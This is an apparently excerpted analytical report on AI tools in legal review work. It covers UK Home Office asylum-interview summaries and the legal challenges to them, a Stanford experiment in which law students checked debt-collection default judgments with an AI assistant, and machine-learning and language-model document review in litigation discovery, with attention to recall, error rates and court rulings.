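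The Home Office can answer that a caseworker reads a transcript more than once. She might read all of it on Monday and write the decision the following week, after working on several other cases. She can then read the summary and look up the passages she needs, instead of rereading much of the transcript to remind herself what the applicant said. Users in the evaluation described the summary as a refresher, which supports this answer. A caseworker's first reading may also go faster if she knows from the start that the claim is about, say, a religious conversion.

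The pilot's figures are compatible with both accounts. Caseworkers spent an average of 49 minutes with the tool, which is enough to read about 12,000 words once at 250 words a minute. Many transcripts may be shorter than that, so the average does not show that anyone skipped pages. It also does not show that caseworkers read everything, because the Home Office did not publish separate times for the first reading and later ones.

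Some caseworkers said in interviews that they had saved very little time because the summary did not show where its statements came from. They had apparently tried to check it against the transcript, which was slow. This supports the critics, because if caseworkers who check the summaries save little time, much of the average saving may come from those who check less.

The summary can still influence a caseworker who reads everything. If it describes a claim as a family dispute, she may pass quickly over an answer on page 31 about a political meeting. She has read the answer in the sense that Norris requires, but without the summary she might have asked whether it changed the claim. Reading the transcript first and the summary second would therefore be safer, though the summary would then save the Home Office time only on later readings.

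The monthly quality check lets a reviewer see which facts a caseworker discussed in her decision, but not which pages she read. The barristers recommend an audit trail of each step and technical measures that make caseworkers open the source material. Staff may find this monitoring intrusive, and opening a page doesn't prove that someone read it carefully. Still, an audit trail would give the department some evidence that caseworkers read the source material, and its whole defence of the tool depends on that claim.

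It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the campaigners found monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they do not show that the tools slow caseworkers down. But any benefit from the tools was too small to offset the other factors.

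### The barristers' opinion and the Home Office's answers

The Open Rights Group published the legal opinion in March 2026. The opinion is based on public information and often treats the lack of a published safeguard as a reason for concern, although the Home Office may have safeguards it has not described. It is written on the current understanding that caseworkers use the tools as an aid and keep their own judgement. It criticises the quality of that aid and the secrecy around it.

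They begin with the duty of enquiry, which requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides something. Because asylum claims can be a matter of life and death, they think the courts would apply this duty strictly. In their view, the Home Office should have done the following before adopting the tools, and should keep monitoring them afterwards:

- measured how often each tool produces inaccurate text
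- assessed whether the tools make asylum decisions worse
- assessed the risk of bias and discrimination
- considered other ways to save time

The pilot and the 203 checks partly address the first of these for the interview summaries, but do much less to address it for the policy search tool. The pilot addressed the second only for screened summaries, and the Home Office said the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups of applicants.

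As another way to save time, the barristers suggest a tool that indexes the transcript without rewriting it. It could list answers 10, 34 and 56 as describing torture, for example, and the caseworker would then have to read those answers in the applicant's own words. Like a summary, the index could miss a passage, but it could not misstate one. The idea has some support from the experiment with law students and legal complaints, in which highlighting saved time and summaries did not.

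The barristers' second point is that the rule on relevant considerations, at issue in *Peko-Wallsend*, requires a caseworker to consider the material facts herself rather than leave that to a tool. They see no legal problem if she uses the summary as an aid and properly considers the full transcript and country notes. But her decision may be unlawful if she relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact. It may also be unlawful if she relies on a false statement in the summary, because the decision would then rest on an error of fact.

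The Home Office's main answer to this point is that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. A spokesperson said this in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The barristers would agree that this part of their case fails if caseworkers do read everything, so the dispute is about what caseworkers do in practice. No court appears to have ruled on the tools yet.

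### The applicant's chance to correct a summary

The barristers' argument about fairness depends less on caseworkers' reading habits. They believe applicants have a common-law right to know that AI is helping to process their claim, to know how it is doing so, and to see the summary. Data-protection law also gives people rights to see and correct inaccurate information about themselves. It has exceptions for immigration control, but the barristers do not expect them to apply here.

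The Home Office told a member of the public that it would not inform applicants about the tool, because it is an additional aid and does not replace the caseworker's review of the full transcript. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about it. The department also refused to publish the model's instructions for writing summaries, citing cybersecurity and possible abuse. The barristers could not see how publication would cause either problem.

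The Home Office's position has some logic. Caseworkers have always made private notes on transcripts, and fairness does not normally require them to show applicants those notes. But the notes reflect what a caseworker found when she read the transcript. She can see the AI summary before she has read anything, and it may omit a fact that would have changed her mind.

The applicant is also unusually well placed to find an omission, because she knows what she said and which parts of it put her in danger. She or her lawyer could read a short summary in minutes and notice if it left out, for example, her arrest. The Home Office already lets applicants correct the interview record, so it could send the summary with the transcript and set a deadline for replies.

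Many applicants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to read the summary, and some would use their reply to add new claims. The department could limit that by accepting only corrections that point to a passage in the transcript. Caseworkers would have to read the replies, which would take up some of the 23 minutes.

At present, an applicant can find out that a fact is missing only if the Home Office refuses her claim and the decision letter does not mention that fact. Even then, she can't tell whether the summary omitted the fact or the caseworker read it and thought it unimportant. Her remedy is an appeal, which may take many months.

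### The AI Playbook and the borders inspector

The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out how departments should use AI. According to the extracts in the barristers' opinion, people should validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. Departments should test a product fully before deployment, check it regularly once it is in use, and give users a way to report problems that triggers a human review. Central departments must also describe, in a public register, the algorithmic tools they use in decisions.

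The Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reports that the Home Office confirmed in reply to a parliamentary question that it had not followed the Playbook's principles. Neither tool was in the register by late October. The Home Office said that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. That is a fair explanation for the pilot but a poor one for the 2026 rollout. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered their summarising tools by then.

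A breach of the Playbook does not automatically make a decision unlawful. The barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole currently binds the Home Office in that way, but they expect judges to refer to it when deciding whether the department acted reasonably and fairly.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration monitors the Home Office's work in this area and is the official best placed to examine the tools. In 2025 the inspectorate found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". Bot Mutiny does not identify the tool, but of the two, only Asylum Policy Search was in general use that year. By late October 2026 the inspectorate had asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the following year. It would not confirm whether those topics included the tools.

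Inspectors have also found caseworkers using AI without approval. According to *Großbritannien*, an article in the partisan Austrian outlet ZurZeit, Chief Inspector John Tuckett reported evidence of staff misusing general chatbots such as Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews. The article links the misuse to a staff shortage and the loss of 882 officials. If the account is right, withdrawing the official tools might lead some caseworkers to use unmonitored chatbots.

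The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations of the rollout but had not done so by late October 2026. It has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still being refined and are at an early stage of deployment. By then Asylum Policy Search had been in general use for more than a year. A useful new evaluation would report how caseworkers decide cases when the summary is wrong, which the pilot could not show.

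### A second summary at the appeal

Appeals correct many of the Home Office's mistakes. Tribunals allow about 36% of the appeals they decide, according to the Refugee Council's analysis in Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. But when Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* described how judges were also turning to AI, 104,400 asylum appeals were waiting, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

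Immigration judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot. It can summarise the bundle (the file of evidence and arguments for an appeal) and produce a timeline of events. It can also list the issues the two sides dispute and put them into a template for the decision. Judges must not use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for their judgments. The courts service says the tool is mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate and does not help to weigh evidence or arguments.

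Listing the disputed issues still involves choosing what matters, as ranking the leases did. A judge may analyse every listed issue herself and not consider one that Copilot left off.

By this stage, two AI summaries may separate what the applicant said from what the judge decides. The first may have influenced the caseworker's refusal letter, and the second condenses the file containing that letter. If the first summary left out a woman's arrest and the refusal letter does not mention it, Copilot may treat the arrest as a minor detail because the Home Office never disputed it. Her account is still in the interview transcript, where the judge can find it if the judge reads that far or someone points it out.

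Judges can also ask Copilot whether a draft decision deals fully with the evidence and submissions. That could catch some omissions, but automated checkers are weak at detecting them, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. If Copilot compares the draft with its own summary of the bundle, it will miss anything the summary left out.

An appeal has a hearing where lawyers can correct misunderstandings, a safeguard that the Home Office's process lacks. The barristers accept that, with this safeguard, AI summaries could help a busy judge manage a case with a lot of correspondence. They were not discussing judgments on asylum claims, but it could work there too if the judge shows both sides the list of disputed issues before the hearing starts. The woman's lawyer could then point out that the arrest is missing from it.

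## A trial of AI help in reviewing debt-collection files

The Home Office removed faulty summaries from its pilot, so it learned little about how well caseworkers catch errors. In a 2026 experiment, researchers at Stanford University left the AI's mistakes in. They gave law students an assistant that recommends whether a debt-collection claim meets each legal requirement, then compared the students' decisions with an answer key. Students with the assistant made fewer errors and worked about a quarter faster than students without it. This is the clearest measured benefit of AI help in reviewing case files, but the gain in accuracy came mostly from fewer wrong rejections, and the court that handles these claims rejects very few of them.

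### Judgments against people who never reply

If a company sues a woman over an old credit-card debt and she does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice* defines as an automatic loss when a party fails to take any action. The company may then be able to take part of her wages. In Los Angeles County, people respond to only 6% of debt-collection lawsuits, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, which reports the experiment. Some people don't know they have been sued, as The Journalist's Resource notes. Fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

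Many of these lawsuits come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and try to collect them. A debt can pass through several owners, so the last one may have the wrong amount or the wrong person. A California law that took effect in 2014 bars courts from giving a debt buyer a default judgment unless the buyer has filed business records backed by a sworn declaration (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California*, which analysed 1.6 million cases, found that default judgments for debt buyers then fell compared with those for original lenders.

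The law protects people only if someone reads the records. In Los Angeles, staff attorneys check the requests. The Rhode Center, the Stanford law centre behind the project, says this already makes the court a national leader. The attorneys receive as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend an average of about four minutes on each. The files in the study averaged 55 pages.

### The audit of judgments already granted

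The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had given a debt buyer a default judgment. They found that:

- 4% had a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, and the court should have refused judgment
- 10% asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, and the court should have reduced the sum
- 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before getting judgment

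If 4% of 30,000 requests a year have a major defect, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 judgments a year. This figure is rough because not every request comes from a debt buyer. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases and found 4 that the court should have refused, 4 that needed a reduced sum and 37 that needed amendment. The share needing a reduced sum more than doubled in the larger audit, so that estimate is particularly uncertain.

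The answer key also involved some judgement. Three law students checked each case against written guidelines, and the majority view counted as correct. Before the third check, two students agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. A defect in the paperwork does not prove the defendant owes nothing, and a debt buyer can often fix it and try again. But the law puts the burden of proof on the debt buyer, and in an undefended case nobody else will point out that the proof is missing.

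### Finding the quotes before writing the recommendation

The assistant checks seven requirements, most of them divided into smaller questions. For each question, it works through these steps:

1. Text recognition software converts the file to text and keeps the layout of the tables.
2. A search picks the 4 or 10 pages that best match the question. The number depends on the requirement.
3. GPT-4.1 copies out the quotes and tables that it needs to answer the question.
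4. Ordinary software looks for each quote in the file, replaces the model's copy with the file's own words, and discards any quote it cannot find.
5. GPT-4.1 receives the remaining quotes and writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer can open each citation and see the passage highlighted on the original page. LEXI, the system for company purchases, also searches for the passages its model quotes, but only after the model has answered. The Stanford team chose to have the evidence picked out first because earlier research had found that this order leads to fewer unsupported claims.

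Step 4 stops invented quotes from reaching the reviewer, but the model can still misinterpret a real one, for example by mistaking the date of a bank statement for the date of a payment. The search can also miss the page with the evidence, so the model never receives it. The researchers say this rarely happened in the 20 cases they used to develop the assistant.

A missed page does less harm here than a missed clause in the lease example, because the debt buyer has to prove each requirement. If the search misses the proof, the assistant should answer "Not Satisfied", which gives the reviewer a reason to look for it. A miss is dangerous when the missed page contradicts one the search found. If the retrieved page dates the last payment to 2022 and the missed page dates it to 2018, the assistant may cite the first page correctly and recommend approving a debt that is too old.

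### How the students did with and without help

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them an 80-minute training course designed with a court attorney. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. Both groups used the same website, with the same list of requirements and links to the same files.

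Students working alone judged about 88% of requirements correctly, and students with the assistant about 94%, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. With the assistant, the average time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. Over seven requirements, that saves about a minute and a half per case. The earlier version of the paper reported nearly the same gains, 4.9 points and 12.6 seconds. The final analysis covers 408 reviews, 204 from each group, which is about half of the 792 that 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would produce. The paper does not explain the gap.

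The table shows the share of correct decisions for each requirement. A lender "writes off" a debt when it stops expecting payment.

| What the reviewer checks | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the four-year limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
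| Debtor's name and last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Every buyer of the debt since the write-off | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Contract or statement showing the debtor agreed | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Declaration sworn by someone who knows the records | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request asks for no more than the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains for the first three requirements are statistically significant. The others could be due to chance, as could the time savings of 18% and 7%.

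Pew Charitable Trusts reports that AI-supported review can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those figures match the largest significant gains in the earlier version, which came from two different requirements. Across all seven requirements, the later version implies about 45% fewer errors and 26% less time. That is still a large improvement, but a court that budgets for a third less review time would save less than it planned.

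On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant scored one to three percentage points higher than the assistant alone. None of these differences is statistically significant, but together they suggest that the students did more than copy the recommendations. On the remaining requirement, the students scored 91% and the assistant 93%, a difference of four or five reviews out of 204, probably because the students overruled some correct recommendations.

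The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but relied on it too much in some cases, accepting mistakes that students working alone had avoided. The assistant made too few mistakes on each requirement to measure this over-reliance precisely, which is why other researchers plant errors on purpose.

### When checking an answer is quicker than finding it

The assistant saved the most time on requirements where the student has to search many pages for one fact. Finding the date of the last payment might mean reading through a complaint, a declaration and a stack of statements. If the assistant gives the date as 4 December 2022 and cites page 2 of the complaint, the student can confirm in seconds that the date is there.

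AI help saved little time in checking that the debtor agreed to the debt, because the reviewer already knows which document to open. It also saved less time in tracing the debt's owners, because even with a citation the reviewer has to follow each sale to the next and work out whether the names and addresses match.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about summaries like those in the asylum pilot. Those summaries had no citations, and citations would not have revealed what they left out.

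The experiment cannot separate the citations' effect on the students' results from that of the recommendations, because no group received recommendations without citations. The researchers drew on earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong answers when they could check the evidence, but became more trusting when given explanations of a model's reasoning. The experiment is consistent with those studies but does not test their findings.

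The Los Angeles court is also trying a tool whose output is much harder to check. In February 2026 it gave half a dozen civil judges access to Learned Hand, which summarises legal motions and drafts tentative rulings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). The judges must review and edit each draft. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, warned that a draft could influence a judge who had not yet formed a view. To check a draft properly, a judge has to work through the arguments, which may take as long as writing the ruling.

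### Most of the gain came from fewer wrong rejections

The accuracy figures combine two very different errors. A reviewer can decide that a file fails a requirement it meets, or miss a real defect. *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026) points out that a wrong rejection delays the debt buyer, which may have to correct its papers, serve them again and start over. A missed defect can cost the defendant money that the court had no right to award.

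Readers can estimate from the published rates how many errors of each kind the students made. Each group made 1,428 decisions, 89 of them on files with a defect.

| | Students alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected a satisfied requirement | 145 | 77 |
| Missed a defect | 22 | 14 |
| All errors | 167 | 91 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from fewer wrong rejections. Defects were so rare that someone who approved every requirement without opening a file would have been right 94% of the time. That would have matched the accuracy of the students who used the assistant, but found none of the 89 defects, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether the review protects anyone.

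Recall is a better measure for the defendant. It rose from 75% (67 of the 89 defects) without the assistant to 84% (75 defects) with it. Six of the eight extra defects were requests for more money than the complaint allowed. The assistant appeared to bring almost no benefit on that requirement, because accuracy rose by only about half a point. But the students caught 17 of 18 such requests instead of 11, while wrongly rejecting about five more valid ones. A defendant would probably accept those wrong rejections in return for the extra defects caught.

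Recall on the debtor's address fell slightly, from 13 of 19 defects found without the assistant to 12 with it. The earlier version had shown small falls on two requirements, the address and the written-off balance. After the researchers dropped some cases from the analysis, the fall for the balance became a rise, from 11 of 14 defects found to 12. With so few defects, one or two students performing poorly can reverse the result.

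The court's staff make the opposite mistake from the students. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none on the grounds that the researchers audited, although 6 had defects serious enough for refusal. Because the staff reject almost nothing, the assistant cannot prevent many wrong rejections. It would have to help the court by catching defects, and the experiment has the least data on that. The researchers suggest that the gain could be larger at the court than among the students, who were already inclined to reject.

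### What happens to a requirement nobody has checked

When a student ran out of time, the website saved the unanswered requirements as satisfied. This is realistic, because a busy attorney with no time to look for a defect usually lets it through. But it favours the debt buyer, whereas the statute forbids judgment until the records are in the file. In a 2018 ruling available on the court-records site Trellis, the judge applied the statute this way, refusing a debt buyer's unopposed request for judgment because the sworn records were missing.

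The default may also have affected the results. Most requirements were satisfied, so a student who ran out of time usually got credit for a correct answer. Students without the assistant were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their accuracy and lowered their recall. The paper does not report how often this happened, but these students averaged just under six minutes per case, well below the limit, so the effect was probably small.

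A court that uses the assistant will also have to choose a default, and it could easily copy the experiment's without discussing it. Treating unchecked requirements as failed would respect the statute but would delay valid claims whenever the staff were busy. A better option is a third label, "not checked", which would keep the request open until someone had checked the requirement and would show the judge which parts of the file nobody had read.

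### From an evening with law students to a year in court

The researchers describe several differences between their experiment and the court. The students were new to this work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases. The session lasted four hours, so it could not show whether people check less carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations. The students also had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit list of requirements, which the court's standard procedure does not include.

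The checklist and the extra time may matter more than the AI. Students working alone rejected 8 of the 11 files with a defect serious enough for refusal, and students with the assistant rejected 9. The students knew they were in a study, which gave them a reason to look hard for defects. Those working alone also wrongly rejected 18% of the files without such a defect, compared with 9% for those with the assistant. Even so, a court that currently refuses no files and wants to change that could start with a printed checklist.

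Spending more time on each request would mean paying for more attorneys. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours a year, about one attorney's working time. The research assistants who built the answer key took 14 minutes per case. At that pace, the requests would take about 7,000 hours a year and require roughly three more attorneys. The researchers agree that hiring would help but note that debt cases are increasing. One of them, the law professor David Freeman Engstrom, told The New York Times that technology had made these lawsuits cheaper to file (*It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026).

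The assistant may not save the court much time either. With its help, the students needed a little over four minutes per case, slightly more than the court's staff spend now. Experienced staff would probably be faster, but if they use the assistant to check requirements they now skip, their reviews could take longer and still be better.

Judges, court attorneys and legal academics worked out the assistant's checks together from the statute, whereas a single engineer wrote the criterion for the Veterans Affairs contracts. This collaboration makes the checks more trustworthy, but also harder to change once they are in the software. Several judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay (second-hand evidence). If they adopt it, someone will have to rewrite and retest the instructions, and until then the assistant will apply the old reading to every file.

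The researchers also tested whether the assistant treats defendants differently by race or gender. They replaced the names in 155 cases with names that people associate with different groups, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They did not test other clues, such as addresses or spending patterns.

The researchers plan a year-long study at the court. In August 2026, Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced new funding to test the assistant and other tools there. Such grants last up to three years, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law's Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab Win Grant*. The team is piloting the assistant but has not yet published results from the court. The most useful comparison would give some attorneys the assistant and others only the checklist, then audit the requests each group approved.

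## Searching millions of documents for a lawsuit

People sued over a debt rarely reply, so only the court's staff can notice a gap in the file. In a contested lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and object to how it searched for them. This exchange is called discovery in America and disclosure in England. It is probably the oldest large-scale practice in which people use software to choose which documents to leave unread. Lawyers began using machine learning for it around 2005, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026). They have since developed ways to estimate what the software misses and rules about who answers for it.

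### Why nobody reads everything

Each side searches its own documents, even though some may damage its case. It must hand over those that match the other side's requests, except privileged ones such as confidential letters to its lawyers.

Reading every page was once the only method. It was already a strain in 1972, when a judge in a dispute over IBM's records described 17 million pages weighing 87 tons. Email then made collections much larger. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which handling 322,524 electronic documents cost about $792,000, or $2.45 each. At that price, five million documents would cost more than $12 million, which is more than many lawsuits are worth.

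For years, lawyers used keyword searches to narrow down the documents they had to read. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced legal practitioners believed that their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. They read only what the searches returned, so they had no way of noticing the relevant documents they had missed.

### How technology-assisted review works

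Technology-assisted review replaces the keywords with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. In its original form, the work goes as follows:

1. Lawyers label a sample of the documents as relevant or not relevant.
2. The classifier learns which words and phrases distinguish the two groups, then ranks all the other documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Lawyers compare its predictions with their own labels on a separate random sample. If the two differ too much, they label more examples and train it again.
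4. People read the documents from the top of the ranking down to a cut-off and decide which ones to hand over.
5. Lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they have missed.

In a later version, called continuous active learning, the classifier retrains as reviewers work, and they keep reading the documents it ranks highest. They stop when few of those documents are relevant.

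The last step estimates what share of the relevant documents the review found, which Blair and Maron's practitioners could not do. Suppose a company's lawyers have found 30,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000. They read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find that 6, or 0.4%, are relevant. Lawyers call this the elusion rate. The same rate across all 900,000 would mean 3,600 missed documents. The collection would then contain about 33,600 relevant documents, and the review's recall would be 30,000 divided by 33,600, or about 89%.

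Another random sample might have contained three or ten missed documents instead of six. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,300 to 7,800 missed documents, which puts recall between about 79% and 96%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples. Reading 6,000 discarded documents instead of 1,500 would roughly halve the width of the range. Precision depends much more on the number of documents read than on their share of the pile, and the same is true of the small share of asylum summaries that Home Office specialists check.

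Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low, because the elusion rate is a percentage of a very large pile of discarded documents. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which only 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant. Reviewers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discards, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Recall is only about 67%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 83%.

### How judges came to accept it

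In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack used results from a public research competition to compare technology-assisted review with people reading every document. The collection contained 569,034 emails, of which between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant to each topic. In the technology-assisted reviews, precision (the share of selected documents that were relevant) ranged from 67% to 88%. The review with the lowest precision found 87% of the relevant documents, and the one with the highest found 69%. Human reviewers found between 25% and 80%.

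Grossman and Cormack had picked two of the competition's most successful teams, one of them from Cormack's own university. William Webber, who studies search systems, re-examined the data later that year. He found that the manual reviewers varied widely in reliability and that the best were about as reliable as the technology-assisted teams. Grossman and Cormack's study is therefore stronger evidence against poorly supervised manual review than against manual review by a good team.

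The New York judge Andrew Peck approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first US court opinion to do so. According to the software vendor Decover, he approved a procedure rather than a particular product. The procedure included a random sample of 2,399 documents, seven rounds of training and a final sample of the discarded documents. The plaintiffs objected that the technology lacked accepted standards of reliability, but Peck reasoned that no method guarantees perfection and that human reviewers are inconsistent too. By 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he wrote that if a party wants to use the method, "courts will permit it".

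In *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), an English High Court judge approved the method, which both sides had agreed to use on about three million documents. The business courts now require parties to consider such technology for collections of more than 50,000 documents, according to PLC Magazine's *Using AI in disclosure* (2026). Lawyers interviewed for the article described continuous active learning as almost routine in large cases.

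### What language models add

Lawyers can instruct a language model with a prompt instead of thousands of labelled examples. The prompt describes what makes a document relevant, much like the manual they would give to human reviewers. They try it on a few documents, correct it, test it on a fresh random sample of about 1,000 and then run it on the whole collection. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software company Relativity, advise that whoever writes the prompt should not see the test documents. Otherwise the writer may adjust the prompt to fit them, and the test would overstate how well the review works.

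In *Results Are In*, Robert Keeling and others at the law firm Redgrave describe testing this approach on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. To be relevant, a document had to contain evidence that the company had complied with federal rules, broken them or recklessly disregarded them. Mentioning opioid sales was not enough. They compared two reviews, one using Relativity aiR, a language-model tool, and the other using Relativity's older classifier with a team of 24 people. An expert who had seen neither result then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them relevant.

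Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026). The table shows the original results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Language model | Older classifier and 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

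The 18 hours do not include reading the documents the model flagged. The percentages imply that it flagged about 10,000, more than two-thirds of them irrelevant. Reading them at the human team's pace would take roughly 300 hours, so a firm that wanted people to check every flagged document would still save most of the time.

Cormack and Grossman object that human reviewers, rather than the technology, caused the difference found in the comparison. In the older process, a document counted as found only if the classifier ranked it highly and a reviewer then agreed that it was relevant. The language model's choices counted without a reviewer's agreement. If the same team had screened those choices too, the model's recall would have been 59.5%. If the team's rejections had been ignored, the older classifier's recall would have been 97.2%, but it sent about three-quarters of the collection to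 reviewers.

Cormack and Grossman also trained a different classifier on only 2,000 of the team's labels, using their own method, published in 2016. It performed about as well as the language model. They have a stake in that result, but Redgrave gave them the data to check. Both methods appear to work on this collection. The language model saves people from labelling 2,000 documents, while the classifier runs in seconds on ordinary hardware and lets lawyers choose the cut-off. Cormack and Grossman could not compare costs because Relativity would not tell them what aiR charges for use beyond a subscriber's allowance.

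Vendors report higher figures from their own customers. Syllo, which sells a system of AI agents for document review, reports an estimated recall of 99.4% and precision of 95.56% on 100,000 documents in a commercial lawsuit. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, which are also hard to compare with the Redgrave result because cases differ so much.

### Why a sample of unread documents can mislead

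The human team in the Redgrave study also checked its own work by sampling the documents it had set aside. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that this check gave a recall of 100%, but the expert's later sample gave 64%.

Cormack and Grossman's figures help explain the gap. Of the 73 documents the expert considered relevant, the classifier ranked about 71 high enough for someone to read, but the reviewers rejected about 24 of those. A sample of unread documents cannot reveal mistakes reviewers made in labelling the documents they read, and the classifier had also learned from those mistakes. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing the final sample from the whole collection instead, and giving it to qualified people who do not know the original labels.

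The expert was fallible too. He later reviewed 151 documents that he had considered irrelevant but the language model had flagged, this time with the model's reasons and quotations beside them. He changed 10 to relevant, and Cameron reports that he moved another six to borderline. Keeling sees this as AI helping an expert find what he had missed, but Cameron calls it automation bias because nobody tested whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive. The expert kept his first answer in about nine cases out of ten, so he was not simply deferring to the model. However, a second expert would have had to judge the 16 changes to show whether they were right.

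Disagreement of this kind limits what any recall figure can show. Cormack and Grossman measured the overlap between two people's selections by dividing the number of documents both considered relevant by the number at least one considered relevant. In earlier studies, professional reviewers' selections overlapped by only 16% to 35%. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, his two selections overlapped by only 60% to 81%. A recall of 88% therefore means that the review found 88% of the documents one particular person would have chosen.

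### Who signs, who objects and who judges

In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign their own name to each response to a request for documents. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies by signing that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must penalise the lawyer, the client or both. The certification is the same whether the lawyer used AI or had a team read every page.

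The lawyer does not certify that the search found everything. As a New York judge wrote in a 2014 case that Ahmadia and colleagues quote, "no one could or should expect perfection from this process". Under the standard of proportionality, a court weighs the burden of further searching against its likely benefit, the sum in dispute, the importance of the issues and the parties' resources. In the invented lawsuit, reading all 900,000 discarded documents at one minute each would take 15,000 hours and yield about 3,600 relevant ones. A judge would probably refuse to order that in a dispute over $200,000, but might order a further search in one over $2 billion.

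The opposing party can challenge the method, but a ruling from July 2026 shows how weak that right can be. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers sued LinkedIn for allegedly monopolising a market. LinkedIn told them it would filter its files with 25 keyword searches and then let Relativity aiR make the final relevance decisions, with people checking samples. The subscribers asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people doing the checks, but Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that a party must identify a "specific deficiency" to examine the other side's search. The subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents, 204,444.

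This is difficult for the subscribers, because the figures they asked for are one of the main ways to discover a deficiency. They may find one in another way, for example if a witness mentions an email that LinkedIn never handed over. The judge also allowed the keyword filter, because reviewing every file would have meant processing several terabytes. Any document that matches none of the 25 searches never reaches the AI tool, so it would not be counted as missed in a recall figure for the tool alone.

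Toal and colleagues welcome the ruling because it applies the usual standards to AI without extra scrutiny. That is consistent, but an opponent gets less information under those standards than under the procedure approved in *Da Silva Moore*. The day after the LinkedIn order was filed, another judge in the same district decided differently in *FTC v. Uber*, which involved an older classifier. The software company DISCO reports that the parties had no agreement about transparency and that one side had specifically challenged the share of documents the tool classified as relevant. The court ordered the party producing the documents to hand over a sample of the irrelevant documents used to train the tool.

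Opponents can get more by negotiating before the search begins. In *James v. Cerebras*, also from July 2026, the parties agreed to log their revisions to AI prompts. They also agreed to test the documents they discarded at a 95% confidence level, with an elusion rate of at most 3% (eDiscovery Today, *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, 2026). Twigger, who discusses discovery rulings on a podcast, called it the first agreement of its kind she had seen. When she read it, she thought she "would never agree to any of this".

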